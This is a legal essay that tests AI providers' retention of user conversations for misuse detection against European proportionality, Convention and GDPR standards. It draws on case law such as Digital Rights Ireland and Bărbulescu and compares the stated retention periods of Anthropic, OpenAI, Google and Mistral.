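# European proportionality and necessity tests applied to the retention of AI conversations for safety monitoring

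## The European tests, shown on one case

European courts use proportionality to decide whether a measure that limits a fundamental right is lawful. Judges ask what the measure is for, whether it works, whether a milder measure would work as well, and whether the benefit justifies the harm. Over several decades they have applied this method to police files, telephone records, DNA databases and intercepted messages, mostly where a state had collected the data or ordered a company to collect it. Companies that offer AI systems now store their users' conversations, partly to detect misuse, and proportionality is the obvious candidate for judging that storage.

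The rights at stake come from two documents. The first, the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union (the Charter), binds the EU's institutions, and the member states when they apply EU law. Article 7 gives everyone a right to respect for their private and family life, home and communications (Official Journal of the European Union, 2007). Article 8 gives everyone a right to the protection of their personal data. Anyone who processes such data must do so fairly, for specified purposes, and with the person's consent or on another legitimate basis in law. The Court of Justice of the European Union in Luxembourg (the Court of Justice) interprets the Charter and can strike down EU legislation that breaches it.

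The European Convention on Human Rights (the Convention) is older, dating from 1950, and covers more countries. It belongs to the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU. Article 8 protects private and family life, home and correspondence, and the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg (the Strasbourg Court) hears complaints that a state has violated it.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is ordinary EU legislation that has applied since 2018 to companies as well as public bodies. It turns the Charter's right to data protection into working rules. A company must have a legal basis for handling personal data, must specify its purposes, and may not keep data in identifiable form for longer than those purposes require.

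### Seven questions under the Charter

Article 52(1) of the Charter packs the conditions for limiting a right into two sentences. In the official text of the European Union (2012), a limitation must "be provided for by law and respect the essence" of the right, and, "subject to the principle of proportionality", it must be necessary and genuinely meet a recognised objective. Spelled out in order, that gives a court seven questions:

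1. Is there an interference, that is, does the measure limit a protected right at all?
2. Does a law provide for it, in terms clear enough for people to foresee how it will apply?
3. Does the measure respect the essence of the right, the core that no aim can justify removing?
4. Does it pursue an aim of general interest that the EU recognises, or protect the rights and freedoms of others?
5. Is it suitable, meaning that it actually helps to achieve the aim?
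6. Is it necessary, or would a less intrusive measure achieve the aim as effectively?
7. Does it survive balancing, so that its benefit outweighs the harm to the right?

Suitability and balancing come from the case law on the word "proportionality"; the article does not name them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) is the authority that advises the EU's lawmakers on personal data. Its *Guidance for co-legislators on key elements of legislative proposals* (2025) puts the last four questions in the order above. It also notes that the Court of Justice applies a stricter version of the sixth question, strict necessity, to limits on private life and data protection that arise from handling personal data.

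### The Convention's version

Article 8(2) of the Convention forbids interference "by a public authority" unless it is in accordance with the law and "necessary in a democratic society" for one of these aims: protecting national security, public safety or the country's economic well-being, preventing disorder or crime, protecting health or morals, or protecting the rights and freedoms of others. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2024) explains how the court's judges interpret each part. The court's registry prepares the guide, which does not bind the judges.

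A rule counts as "law" here only if people can find it and can foresee to a reasonable degree, with legal advice if needed, when the authorities may act on it. It must also contain safeguards against arbitrary use. A measure without such a basis violates Article 8, and the judges need not consider its aim or necessity.

The Strasbourg judges usually deal with the aim briefly, and the main argument tends to be about necessity. In *Dudgeon v. the United Kingdom* (1981), the Court held that "necessary" means much more than "useful", "reasonable" or "desirable". The state has to show a "pressing social need" for the interference, give relevant and sufficient reasons, and keep the measure proportionate to its aim. National authorities assess that need first, and the judges allow them some leeway, called the margin of appreciation. The margin depends on the issue and on the seriousness of the interests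 at stake. It is wide, for example, on delicate moral questions where European states have no consensus.

The two tests overlap a good deal, and the EDPS calls their criteria similar. But the Charter test includes a separate question about the essence of a right, which Article 8(2) lacks. The Charter test also treats suitability, less intrusive means and balancing as separate steps, at least in principle. The Strasbourg Court tends to weigh everything together under "necessary in a democratic society", so it can decide a case without settling whether a milder measure would have worked. It also allows national authorities a margin of appreciation because it is an international court reviewing their choices. The Court of Justice has no such reason for restraint when it reviews the EU's own legislation.

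Article 52(3) of the Charter links the Charter and Convention tests. Where a Charter right corresponds to a Convention right, it has the same meaning and scope, though EU law may give more protection. The official explanations to the Charter, reprinted in *Article 52* by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), list the corresponding rights. They match the Charter's Article 7, on private life, with Article 8 of the Convention, but the list does not include the Charter's Article 8, on personal data. Strasbourg case law therefore sets the minimum protection for private life under the Charter, while data protection is a separate right that the Court of Justice can develop further.

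The explanation of Article 7 of the Charter, which charter.humanrights.at reproduces, also equates the permitted limits on that right with those in Article 8(2) of the Convention. For that right, the Charter's reference to the "general interest" therefore differs less from the Convention's list of aims than its more open wording suggests. The explanations do not have the force of law, but courts must give them due regard.

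### Digital Rights Ireland, step by step

In March 2006 the EU adopted Directive 2006/24, which required member states to make telephone and internet companies keep records of their customers' communications for between 6 and 24 months. The records covered who contacted whom, when, for how long, by what service, on what equipment and, for mobile phones, from where. They did not include what people said or wrote. National authorities could obtain the records under rules each state was to set.

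Digital Rights Ireland, a company that owned a mobile phone, challenged the scheme in the Irish High Court that August. In Austria, the government of Carinthia province and more than 11,000 individuals also brought actions. The Irish and Austrian courts asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether the directive was compatible with the Charter. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), a panel of fifteen judges declared the directive invalid.

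The judges readily found that storing the data was an interference in itself and that access by the authorities was a further one. It made no difference whether the information was sensitive or whether anyone had been inconvenienced. They considered the interference wide-ranging and "particularly serious", which influenced much of their later analysis. Taken together, the records could reveal people's daily habits, where they lived, their movements and their social circles. And because companies stored the data, and authorities later used it, without informing customers, people were likely to feel that they were under constant surveillance.

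The Court of Justice made no separate finding on the second question, a basis in law. It recited the requirement but criticised the directive's vagueness only later, under necessity. The EDPS observes that the Court of Justice often treats clarity and foreseeability as part of necessity and proportionality, and the Strasbourg Court sometimes merges the two questions as well.

The directive passed the essence test. It respected the essence of the right to private life because it did not allow authorities to learn the content of communications, and the essence of the right to data protection because it contained at least some principles of data security. A stored AI conversation is content, so an AI provider could not simply rely on the reasoning about private life.

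The judges also accepted the directive's aim. Although the directive formally harmonised national rules, they found that its material objective was to fight serious crime, and held that this was an objective of general interest. They added that Article 6 of the Charter guarantees security as well as liberty.

The Court of Justice set a low bar for suitability. A measure seems to pass if it helps somewhat, even if determined offenders can get round it. Two of the Austrian applicants and the Portuguese government objected that criminals could use anonymous services, or forms of communication that the directive did not cover. The judges agreed that this limited what retention could achieve, but found retention suitable because the records still gave investigators additional opportunities to shed light on serious crime.

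The directive failed the necessity test. The judges first decided that their review had to be strict. EU lawmakers normally have some discretion, but it narrows depending on the nature of the right and the seriousness of the interference. The judges took this principle from *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom*, a 2008 European Court of Human Rights judgment about stored fingerprints and DNA. They wrote that the fight against organised crime and terrorism was "of the utmost importance", but that this did not by itself make the retention necessary.

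The judges then went through what the directive failed to limit, starting with the people it covered. It applied to every subscriber and every common means of electronic communication, and so to practically the whole European population, including people without even a remote link to serious crime. It made no exception for people whose communications fall under professional secrecy, such as lawyers. It also didn't require any relationship between the stored data and a threat to public security. As possible relationships, they gave the examples of data from a particular period or area, or from a circle of people likely to be involved in a serious crime. All the later case law distinguishes between general and targeted retention. General retention, which the Court of Justice calls "general and indiscriminate", means storing everyone's data without any link between each person and the threat.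 Targeted retention means storing only the data of people, places or accounts chosen by objective criteria.

The directive restricted access just as loosely. It left each state to define "serious crime" and to write its own conditions for obtaining the records. It set no objective criterion to limit how many officials could see them. The judges stressed above all that it did not require a court or independent body to approve requests beforehand.

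The minimum retention period of 6 months applied to every category of data, however useful it might be to an investigation. States could choose any period between 6 and 24 months without having to base the choice on objective criteria.

The court also criticized the directive's data security rules under Article 8 of the Charter. The directive let companies consider cost when deciding how well to protect the data. It did not ensure that the data would be irreversibly destroyed at the end of the retention period, and it allowed storage outside the EU, where an independent European authority could not fully check compliance.

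The Court of Justice did not discuss the seventh question, balancing, in a separate section. After listing these defects, it concluded that the legislature had exceeded the limits of proportionality.

The judges tested whether the directive contained limits and safeguards that kept the interference to the minimum. This differs somewhat from the textbook test of necessity, in which a court compares the measure with a milder alternative and asks whether the alternative would work as well. The judges hinted at targeted retention but never examined whether it would catch as many offenders. The test they applied may be harder for whoever defends the measure to meet.

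The conclusion also rests on all the defects together, so the judgment alone does not settle whether general retention is always unlawful or whether tight rules on access, time and security could have made it lawful. Several governments acted on the second reading. *Data retention and the future of large-scale surveillance* (Mitsilegas, Guild and colleagues, 2022) reports that member states kept their national retention laws or passed new ones, many of which allowed the same generalised surveillance. Later cases included *Tele2 and Watson* in 2016, in which the Court of Justice found the national schemes before it in breach of EU law, and *La Quadrature du Net* in 2020, on the limits of the national security exception. Mitsilegas and colleagues read the 2014 judgment as a rejection of general retention as a model, but warn that the later rulings risk allowing mass surveillance again on the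 basis of a growing range of public interests.

### From a test to a checklist

A judgment of this kind comes years after the legislation, eight in this case. In its May 2025 guidance, the EDPS advises the European Commission, Parliament and Council to ask the same questions while legislation is still being drafted. Much of the guidance amounts to a checklist of the 2006 directive's defects.

Drafters should first assess how serious the interference is, because that determines how detailed the rules must be. The EDPS lists factors that the Court of Justice has treated as relevant, such as sensitive data, large scale, people's lack of awareness, and the possibility of drawing precise conclusions about their private lives. As a rule of thumb, processing that involves two or more of these factors is probably a serious interference.

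The rest of the list concerns the text of the proposal. Drafters check whether it states a specific purpose, makes clear who is responsible for the data, and specifies which kinds of data and people are affected. They also check whether it sets a storage period or makes one easy to work out, names any authority or third party that will receive the data, and restricts people's rights over their own data. On necessity, drafters have to ask whether a less intrusive measure could achieve the desired outcome, and demonstrate the answer. On balancing, they weigh the importance of the objective against the seriousness of the interference, and safeguards that reduce the risk count in the measure's favour.

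A 2022 EDPS opinion shows how the list applies in practice. The Commission had proposed that police forces across the EU automatically search one another's databases, including DNA profiles and facial images, in connection with any criminal offence. The EDPS wanted those searches limited to individual investigations into serious crimes. It also found that the Commission had not sufficiently demonstrated the need for automated exchange of police records, and asked for strong additional safeguards if lawmakers adopted it anyway.

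The EDPS warns against applying the guidance "in a formalistic manner" and says it is not a checklist for supervision, in which the EDPS enforces the law against EU bodies. A drafter who satisfies every item still has to assess each case individually. An AI company that borrowed the list could rely on it even less, because the guidance is not addressed to companies.

Courts made these tests for states, so it is unclear whether they can apply to an AI provider's logs and, if they can, whether the logs would pass. In *Digital Rights Ireland*, telephone companies held the data, but a legislature had ordered them to, and the judges assessed that legislation. An AI provider that stores conversations to detect misuse has mostly made that decision itself, and its rules are in a privacy policy rather than a statute. Article 8(2) of the Convention mentions only public authorities. However, the EDPS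 writes that the standards in Article 8 of the Charter apply to processing "by the State or any other actor", and the GDPR applies similar ideas of purpose and necessity to the private sector.

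## What AI providers keep for safety purposes

AI providers rewrite their privacy policies and help pages every few months, so the date of each version matters. Four companies publish enough detail to compare: Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini) and the French company Mistral AI (Vibe, called Le Chat until July 2026).

### History, training and safety

Much of what providers store is unrelated to misuse, and most of that is the user's own chat history. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* describes the usual arrangement, in which a chat stays in the account until the user deletes it.

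Providers also keep conversations to train later models, and consumers can normally refuse this. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company may keep a Claude user's chats for up to five years in de-identified form (without the details that link them to the user) if the user allows training on them. Anthropic introduced the five-year period in autumn 2025.

Retaining data for safety lets a provider look for misuse and act on it. None of the four companies describes a setting that lets an ordinary consumer turn this retention off.

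Because one stored copy can serve all these purposes, it is hard to isolate what is kept for safety. This is easiest to see when the user has opted out of everything else. OpenAI does not train on temporary chats in ChatGPT, and they join the user's saved chats only if the user chooses to save them. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* says the company may still keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

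### One conversation, from prompt to deletion

Suppose a woman in Vienna uses a personal Claude account to ask how to get into a router whose password she has lost. An intruder might ask the same question. An older version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* names Anthropic Ireland, Limited as the controller for users in her region. Under the GDPR, the controller decides why and how personal data is used, and so carries most of the legal duties.

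Automated classifiers, programs that estimate whether a text is harmful, first check a user's prompt. For Anthropic's most capable models, there are two rounds of checks. *Covered Models*, the company's page listing those models, mentions real-time classifiers and automated systems that assess stored conversations afterwards. The result is a safety score, a number or label for how likely the conversation is to involve misuse.

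The prompt and the answer go into the user's chat history. Anthropic sets no expiry date for ordinary chats; it keeps personal data for as long as is "reasonably necessary" for its purposes. If the user deletes a chat, it disappears from the history at once, and Anthropic deletes it from its back-end storage within 30 days.

If Anthropic's automated systems flag a conversation as a violation of the usage policy, the company keeps the prompts and answers for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven. Presumably the user can't shorten these periods by deleting the conversation, since someone who had misused the service could then erase the evidence, but Anthropic doesn't state this. It also doesn't say whether the two years run from the conversation or from the flag, or whether the ordinary retention rules apply again if a human reviewer finds that the classifier was wrong. Because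 the scores can outlast the text by five years, there may be a long period when nobody can check a score against the conversation that produced it.

The seven-year period applies to flagged conversations. Anthropic gives no period for the scores of all the others.

Anthropic may keep chats for longer than two years, because it reserves the right in all cases to keep them as the law requires, to resolve disputes, or "as necessary to combat violations of our Usage Policy". This last exception has no time limit and, as worded, is not restricted to flagged chats.

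A flag also weakens the separation between using conversations for safety and using them for training. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms, reproduces passages from the privacy policy that Anthropic put into effect on 8 July 2026. Under that policy, Anthropic uses flagged conversations to improve its detection of harmful content, enforce its policies or advance AI safety research, even when the user has opted out of training. It separates the text from the user's ID before training its internal safety models, but may reconnect the two to enforce its terms. The July version also widened the grounds for this use from potential violations of the usage policy to "harmful content" or potential violations of any of Anthropic's policies. *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, Anthropic's own summary of the July changes, says that users control whether their conversations improve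 its models, but does not mention the exception for flagged chats.

Anthropic lists several legal bases under the GDPR for processing data to prevent abuse. The main one is legitimate interests, in Article 6(1)(f), which lets a company process data without consent if the processing is necessary for such an interest and the person's own interests do not override it. Anthropic describes its interest as protecting its business, employees and users from illegal activities, inappropriate behaviour and harmful violations of its terms. It also relies on legal obligations. In July it added consent, which it uses, for example, when users verify their identity with biometric data, and vital interests, which is meant for protecting someone's life.

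### The 30-day rule of June 2026

Some business customers, but never consumers, had zero data retention, under which a provider does not store prompts or answers after processing a request. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic withdrew this arrangement for what it calls Mythos-class models, its most capable group. The group includes Claude Mythos 5, which only approved partners may use, and Claude Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model with additional safeguards, particularly on cybersecurity and biology.

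Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* sets out the original terms, under which Anthropic keeps all prompts and outputs of these models for 30 days on every platform that offers them, including the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Customers must turn on retention to use the models, but can keep zero retention for older ones. Anthropic's stated reason is that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. The rule changed nothing for consumers, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

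The June text came with fairly specific limits on access. Employees could not see a conversation unless the customer asked in writing or a flag indicated "potential serious harm". Only a small set of approved reviewers could then look at it, using tools that blocked exporting, copying and downloading. A tamper-proof log recorded each access. Anthropic would delete the data automatically after 30 days, except in rare cases where it was part of a safety investigation or the law required the company to keep it.

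The October version of Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) still promises approved reviewers and a tamper-proof log, and adds that no staff can read the conversations by default. But a flag for "potential harm" is now enough for human review, and is given only as an example of when review can happen. The sentence about export and copying is gone. The exception for longer storage previously required a safety investigation; it now covers anything the automated systems have flagged, and the page sets no maximum for flagged data. The new wording may describe the same practice more loosely, but a court looking for binding limits would find fewer in it than in the June text.

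In November, Anthropic's list of covered models included Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 and gave the retention period as "at least 30 days". It kept the older exception for safety investigations. Anthropic has published 30 days as a fixed period on another page.

Anthropic soon made exceptions to its retention rule. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* acknowledges that many businesses, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models with data retention. It announces a system in which customers can hold the stored data themselves, and offers eligible customers zero retention on the Fable models until that system is ready. It also says that Anthropic did not introduce retention to train on business data, which the company says it never does without explicit permission. The zero-retention offer covers businesses' internal applications and, in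 some cases, products that other companies build on Claude, but individual users cannot apply for it.

The page also sets out the access limits only for business customers. Both versions state that consumer plans are unaffected, and then that the rest of the text applies to organisations with zero data retention. She therefore cannot rely on that page for the approved reviewers or the access log, even if Anthropic in practice treats her conversation the same way.

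### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), dated 24 August, applies to individual users in the European Economic Area (EEA), the United Kingdom and Switzerland. OpenAI Ireland Limited is the controller for users in the EEA and Switzerland. The policy allows OpenAI to prevent misuse by "monitoring any Content submitted or exchanged on our platforms". Content includes prompts, files, images, audio, video, data from connected services and messages between users. The monitoring can therefore cover everything a person types or uploads, even if nothing about the account looks suspicious.

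OpenAI removes deleted conversations from its systems within 30 days, unless it has already de-identified the text for training or needs to keep it longer for safety or legal reasons. It deletes temporary chats automatically within the same period, with the same exception for safety and legal reasons.

OpenAI gives examples of longer storage but no figures. If it bans an account or a piece of content for violating its usage policies, it may keep the data to protect its services against fraud, abuse and other violations. A ban goes further than the automated flag that triggers Anthropic's two-year retention, but OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, does not publish a normal maximum. The ban is also only one example of a general exception, which covers any case in which OpenAI needs data to address fraud and abuse or for security reasons. To decide how long to keep data, OpenAI considers its purpose,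 the amount and sensitivity of the information, the risk from unauthorised use, and its legal duties.

OpenAI bases its monitoring on legal obligation where it has one, and otherwise on its own and third parties' legitimate interests. When it monitors to protect people's rights and safety, it also cites the interests of "broader society". It also relies on vital interests, for instance when it alerts a parent to a serious danger to a teenager. The table of legal bases does not identify the laws that require OpenAI to monitor for misuse, so a reader can't tell how much of the monitoring is compulsory.

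Different rules apply to the API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their own products. According to its developer documentation, OpenAI creates "abuse monitoring logs" for API use by default. These may contain prompts, answers and the output of its classifiers. OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if reasonably necessary to protect its services or others from harm.

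Approved customers can have their content left out of these logs. In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) reaffirmed that option for its most capable models and previewed Private Safety Processing, a way to look for misuse across several requests under zero retention. If a classifier detects possible child sexual abuse material in an image, OpenAI still keeps the image for manual review, whatever the customer's settings. OpenAI may also withdraw zero retention on particular models from specific customers, after notifying them in writing, where this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It then keeps and reviews only content that its classifiers have flagged. Anthropic's June rule covered every customer who used the model, whereas OpenAI's withdrawal rule applies to a particular customer and a particular risk, so it is closer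 to what the Court of Justice calls targeted retention.

### Google and Mistral

Google's retention periods depend mainly on a setting called Keep activity. When it is on, Google saves a user's Gemini chats for 18 months by default, and the user can change this to 3 months, 36 months or no automatic deletion. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), updated on 13 October, and the accompanying questions and answers state that when the setting is off, Google still keeps new chats for 72 hours, as it does temporary chats. It does so to respond to the user, process feedback and protect "Google, our users and the public". Google's example of protection is having the chats available after a system failure, which is a different purpose from detecting misuse of the service.

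Google keeps chats for 72 hours when Keep activity is off, while OpenAI allows itself 30 days for temporary chats. This comparison makes Google's retention look somewhat shorter than it is, because human reviewers may see chats even when the setting is off, and Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes the original. Google does not make clear which period applies to a chat that it reviews only for safety while the setting is off.

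The three-year store also mixes purposes, since reviewers look at chats both to improve Gemini's answers and to deal with violations of Google's terms. Google disconnects chats from the account before sending them to outside reviewers, so those copies are presumably more useful for improving models and filters than for identifying repeat offenders. Separately, Google keeps "some data" for longer where it needs it for security or to prevent fraud and abuse, but does not say what data or for how long. Google relies on legitimate interests as its legal basis for detecting and preventing abuse, and on legal obligation where a law or a valid government request requires it to process data.

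Under the 28 November version of Mistral AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025), Mistral keeps chats from its assistant until the user deletes the conversation or the account. For most uses of its API, it keeps prompts and answers for a rolling 30 days to monitor for abuse, unless the customer has activated zero data retention. The policy sets no separate retention period for flagged conversations. ConductAtlas (2026) compared the version that took effect on 27 July 2026 with the previous one and found the rule on chats unchanged apart from the assistant's new name.

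Mistral treats moderation and abuse monitoring as part of performing its contract with the user, while the other three rely mainly on legitimate interests as their legal basis. The GDPR's general right to object applies to processing based on legitimate interests but not on a contract.

Mistral is also clearer than Anthropic about who is responsible for business data. A provider normally handles a business customer's data as a processor, following the instructions of the customer, who is the controller. Mistral AI's *Data Processing Addendum* makes Mistral the controller for automated moderation and API abuse monitoring. Anthropic doesn't say in its pages on the 30-day rule which role it takes when it stores a customer's prompts for its own safety work.

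### Details missing from the policies

A court would want to know how many conversations the classifiers flag and how many of those flags are mistaken. None of the four companies gives these figures in its retention terms, or promises to tell users when it has flagged their conversations.

The companies also do not explain why they chose their retention periods. Anthropic argues that it has to keep data for "a meaningful period of time" to connect events across accounts, but does not say why that should be 30 days rather than 10 or 60. It gives no reason for keeping flagged conversations for two years or their scores for seven. For chats that users never delete, it is often impossible to tell how much of the storage is for safety, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral keep them as history and do not say how far back their safety systems may search.

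### The periods side by side

The table leaves out ordinary chat history and training data, except where a provider uses the same store for safety.

| Provider and service | Data kept | Trigger | Period | Stated purpose | Legal basis claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, consumer | Prompts and answers | Automated flag for a policy violation | Up to 2 years | Combating policy violations | Mainly legitimate interests; also legal obligation and vital interests |
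| Anthropic, consumer | Safety scores | Automated flag for a policy violation | Up to 7 years | Combating policy violations | As above |
| Anthropic, business | Prompts and outputs | Any use of a covered model, unless exempted | 30 days; longer if flagged or legally required | Detecting misuse across requests | Not stated in the rule |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | Temporary chats | Every temporary chat | Up to 30 days, with exceptions | Safety | Legitimate interests or legal obligation |
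| OpenAI, ChatGPT | Banned content and data of banned accounts | Ban | No limit stated | Preventing fraud, abuse and other violations | Legitimate interests or legal obligation |
| OpenAI, API | Prompts, answers and classifier outputs | API use, unless exempted | Up to 30 days, with exceptions | Enforcing policies and reducing harmful use | Not stated in the API documentation |
| Google, Gemini | Temporary chats and chats with Keep activity off | Every such chat | 72 hours | Responding, processing feedback and protecting Google, users and the public | Contract for responses; legitimate interests for safety |
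| Google, Gemini | Chats seen by human reviewers | Selection for review | Up to 3 years | Improving services and addressing violations | Legitimate interests |
| Mistral AI, API | Prompts and answers | Most API use, unless zero retention is active | 30 rolling days | Monitoring abuse | Contract |
| Mistral AI, assistant | Prompts and answers | Every chat | Until the user deletes the chat or account | Providing the service; also moderation | Contract |

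## Whether the tests bind a private company

An AI provider accused of breaching the Charter can reply that it is not a state. Article 51(1), which defines the Charter's scope, does not mention companies, and neither does Article 8(2) of the Convention. The provider can add that nobody has to use a chatbot. People cannot opt out of the police or, in practice, the telephone network, but the woman in Vienna who asked Claude about her router could have used another company's service or looked for the manual.

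The point about choice is reasonable but weaker than it seems. She could choose which company kept her question, but none of the four providers describes a way to opt out of storage for safety, so she might have had to run a model on her own computer to avoid that storage. The point about states is correct, but companies still have to respect much of the content of both documents, mostly because of the GDPR and occasionally because a court applies the Charter between private parties.

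### The Charter between private parties

In two 2018 judgments, the Court of Justice applied Charter rights directly to private employers. In one, *Egenberger*, a German Protestant association had not interviewed a job applicant who belonged to no church. The Court held that the Charter's ban on religious discrimination is enough on its own to give a person a right against another private party, and that national courts must disregard legislation that prevents them from enforcing it.

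In *Bauer*, two widows claimed payment for annual leave that their husbands had not taken before they died. One husband had worked for a private business, and the judges held that the Charter right to paid leave bound that employer too. They reasoned that Article 51(1) names the EU and its member states but does not deal with the duties of private individuals, so it does not always rule out such duties.

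A right in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights can bind a private company directly in limited cases, which lawyers call horizontal effect. The dispute must fall within a field that EU law covers, and the right must be mandatory and complete enough to work without further legislation. Workers' right to information and consultation did not meet the second condition in *Association de médiation sociale* (2014), because the Charter leaves the details to EU and national law.

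The Court of Justice has not directly decided whether the rights to private life and data protection pass the same test. Article 8 of the Charter seems fairly complete, since it gives the right to everyone and lists conditions for handling data. But it also allows processing on a legitimate basis "laid down by law", which requires legislation. The Court has had little reason to settle the question, because data protection legislation already applies to companies and the Court can interpret it in the light of the Charter. It did so in *Google Spain* (2014), where it relied on Articles 7 and 8 to hold that a search engine must sometimes remove links to lawfully published information about a person.

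### The state's duty to protect people from private intrusion

In *X and Y v. the Netherlands* (1985), the Strasbourg Court held that Article 8 of the Convention can require a state to protect private life even in relations between individuals. This duty to act, rather than only refrain from interfering, is called a positive obligation. When a private party intrudes on someone's private life, the defendant before the Court is still the state, for failing to provide protection.

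The closest case to AI monitoring is *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017). Bogdan Bărbulescu worked in sales for a private company in Bucharest and, at its request, opened a Yahoo Messenger account to answer customers. The company banned personal use of its computers. In July 2007 it recorded his messages for about a week and accused him of using the account for personal messages. When he denied it, the company produced a 45-page transcript that included messages to his brother and his fiancée, some about his health and sex life. It then dismissed him, and the Romanian courts sided with the company.

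The Strasbourg Court's Grand Chamber, its panel of seventeen judges for the most important cases, found by eleven votes to six that Romania had failed to protect his private life and correspondence. The judges listed what a national court should examine:

- whether the employer gave clear notice of the monitoring in advance
- how much it monitored, for how long, and how many people saw the results
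- whether it had legitimate reasons, which must be weightier for reading messages than for recording that someone sent them
- whether a less intrusive method was available
- what the consequences were for the employee, and how the employer used the results
- whether there were adequate safeguards, especially against reading the content without prior notice

The Romanian courts had not even established whether Bărbulescu knew beforehand that his employer might read his messages.

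The Bărbulescu questions are close to the proportionality test, with advance notice partly taking the place of the legal basis required of public authorities. A national court could put nearly all of them to an AI provider. It might judge the provider less strictly, because an employee depends on his employer for his income and a chatbot user can usually leave. The provider also has to process the message in order to answer it, whereas Bărbulescu's employer was not a party to his conversation with his fiancée. However, the Strasbourg court was most concerned about access to the content of communications, which AI providers store.

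Monitoring can sometimes be justified even without notice. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), supermarket managers installed hidden cameras after heavy losses and told staff only about the visible ones. The judges applied similar criteria and found no violation, partly because the managers had a reasonable suspicion of serious misconduct. They also warned that a slight suspicion of wrongdoing would not justify secret filming. An AI provider that runs its classifiers on every conversation starts with no suspicion of the individual user, so it would struggle to rely on this exception.

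The woman in Vienna cannot bring a case against Anthropic at the European Court of Human Rights. She would have to use the Austrian courts first, and if they gave her too little protection, she could then bring a case against Austria at the European Court. Austria would presumably cite the GDPR as the protection it offers.

### The legitimate interests test

The GDPR binds companies directly, and the Court of Justice treats it as a means of protecting fundamental rights. The Court's *Koninklijke Nederlandse Lawn Tennisbond* (*KNLTB*, 2024) concerned the Dutch tennis association, which had sold its members' contact details to two sponsors, a seller of sports goods and an operator of lotteries and casino games. The Dutch data protection authority fined the association €525,000, and the association argued that it had a legitimate interest in offering its members discounts.

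The judges began with the purpose of the GDPR, which is a high level of protection for the data protection right in Article 8(1) of the Charter. A company may process personal data only on a legal basis listed in Article 6 of the GDPR. Courts must interpret every basis other than consent restrictively, and the company has to prove that it processes the data lawfully, fairly and transparently. An AI provider in a dispute with a regulator therefore can't defend its storage just by saying that nobody has shown it to be excessive.

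The test for legitimate interests is older than the GDPR. The Court of Justice's *Rigas satiksme* (2017) interpreted the same rule in the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced. A taxi passenger in Riga had opened a door into a passing trolleybus, and the trolleybus company wanted to sue. The police gave the company the passenger's name but withheld his address and identity number. The judges set out three conditions, all of which must hold:

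1. The company, or a third party, pursues a legitimate interest.
2. It needs to process the personal data for that interest.
3. The fundamental rights and freedoms of the person concerned do not take precedence.

The table sets these conditions beside the seven questions of Article 52(1).

| Question under Article 52(1) | Nearest question for a company relying on legitimate interests | How they compare |
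|---|---|---|
| Is there an interference? | Does the company process personal data? | Easier to answer; storage is enough |
| Does a law provide for it? | Does the company have a legal basis, and has it told people? | Much weaker |
| Does it respect the essence of the right? | None | Missing as a separate step |
| Is there a recognised aim of general interest? | Is the interest legitimate? | Weaker; a commercial interest can qualify |
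| Is it suitable? | None, though a court can ask this under necessity | Not a separate step |
| Is it necessary? | Is the processing strictly necessary for the interest? | Similar wording, but the company picks the interest |
| Does it survive balancing? | Do the person's rights override the interest? | Similar; an even balance favours the company |

The fourth row comes from *KNLTB*, in which the Court of Justice rejected the Dutch authority's argument that only interests recognised by law count. A wide range of interests can qualify, including commercial ones, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's summary of the ruling. Which of an AI provider's aims qualify is a separate question.

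The two necessity tests look almost identical, because the Court of Justice repeated in *Rigas satiksme* that limits on data protection must stay within what is strictly necessary. But it applied the standard rather lightly. The Latvian data protection agency had pointed to two other ways of getting the passenger's details, through the civil registry or a court order, and the Latvian court doubted that either would work. The Court of Justice did not examine them, and reasoned only that a name alone was not precise enough to sue someone. Its review was much less strict than in *Digital Rights Ireland*, but the intrusion was also far smaller, involving one address for one lawsuit. A court reviewing the storage of millions of conversations would have good reason to be stricter.

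Balancing depends on the circumstances of each case. The judges in *Rigas satiksme* mentioned two factors, whether the data was already publicly available and whether the person was a child. AI conversations are usually private and some users are minors, so both factors can count against a provider. The GDPR's preamble adds a third factor, which is what people can reasonably expect when they hand over their data. Most users probably expect a provider to check for misuse, but it is less clear that they expect it to keep a mistakenly flagged question for two years.

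The GDPR is more demanding than Article 52(1) in one respect. A person may object, on grounds relating to her own situation, to processing that rests on legitimate interests. An even balance between her interests and the company's is then no longer enough, and the company must stop unless it demonstrates compelling grounds that override her interests or needs the data for legal claims.

Safeguards also count in the balancing. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation draft from the board of European data protection authorities, restate the three conditions and allow companies to reduce the risks with technical or organisational measures. The draft concerns data collected from websites for training, but the same reasoning would let an AI provider strengthen its case by restricting who can read stored conversations.

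### Why consent and contract fit badly

A provider could avoid the balancing test if another legal basis applied. Consent seems hard to rely on for safety monitoring, even though people choose to use the service. Under the GDPR, it must be free, specific, informed and unambiguous, and people can withdraw it at any time, as anyone planning to misuse the service would. If the provider refuses to serve people who decline, it is doubtful that the others agreed freely.

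In *KNLTB* the judges suggested that the tennis association could have asked its members before passing on their details. Asking first is a sensible alternative for advertising, where a refusal means the sponsor loses a possible customer. It would not work for misuse detection, because the users the provider most needs to monitor could refuse.

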